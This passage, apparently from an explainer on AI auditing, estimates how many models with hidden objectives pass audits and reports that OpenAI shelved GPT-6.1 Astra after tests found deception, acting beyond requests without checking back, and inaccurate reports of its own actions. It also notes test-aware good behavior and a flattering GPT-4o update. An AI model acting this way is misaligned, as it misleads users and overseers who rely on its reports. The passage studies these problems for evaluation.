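How reassuring such a report should be depends on how often audits succeed. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and that auditors never accuse an honest one. If they find 58% of the hidden objectives, as the investigator did with its best tool, they miss 21. The share of models with a hidden objective is then 5% before the audit and 2.2% among those that pass. If they find only 22.2%, the average for the hardest models, the share among those that pass is 3.9%. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better in it than it would with customers, which makes good behavior in tests weaker evidence.

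### GPT-6.1 Astra

Bad behavior in tests is more informative, and developers sometimes act on it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, and says the model had been due in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what someone had asked for without checking back. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) adds that it could fail to report its actions accurately.

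Users would have had trouble noticing that last problem. When a coding agent says it has fixed a program and everything now works, the user has to inspect the changes to check, and many people use such agents to avoid doing that. A tester can set a task with a known outcome and compare the model's report with that outcome.

OpenAI had launched its flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts, but this time it decided against the release because of the test results. Outsiders can't check how serious the problems were, and none of these reports gives their cause. The model may have learned to make its work look successful, or it may have kept poor track of what it had done. OpenAI didn't need to know which to make its decision.
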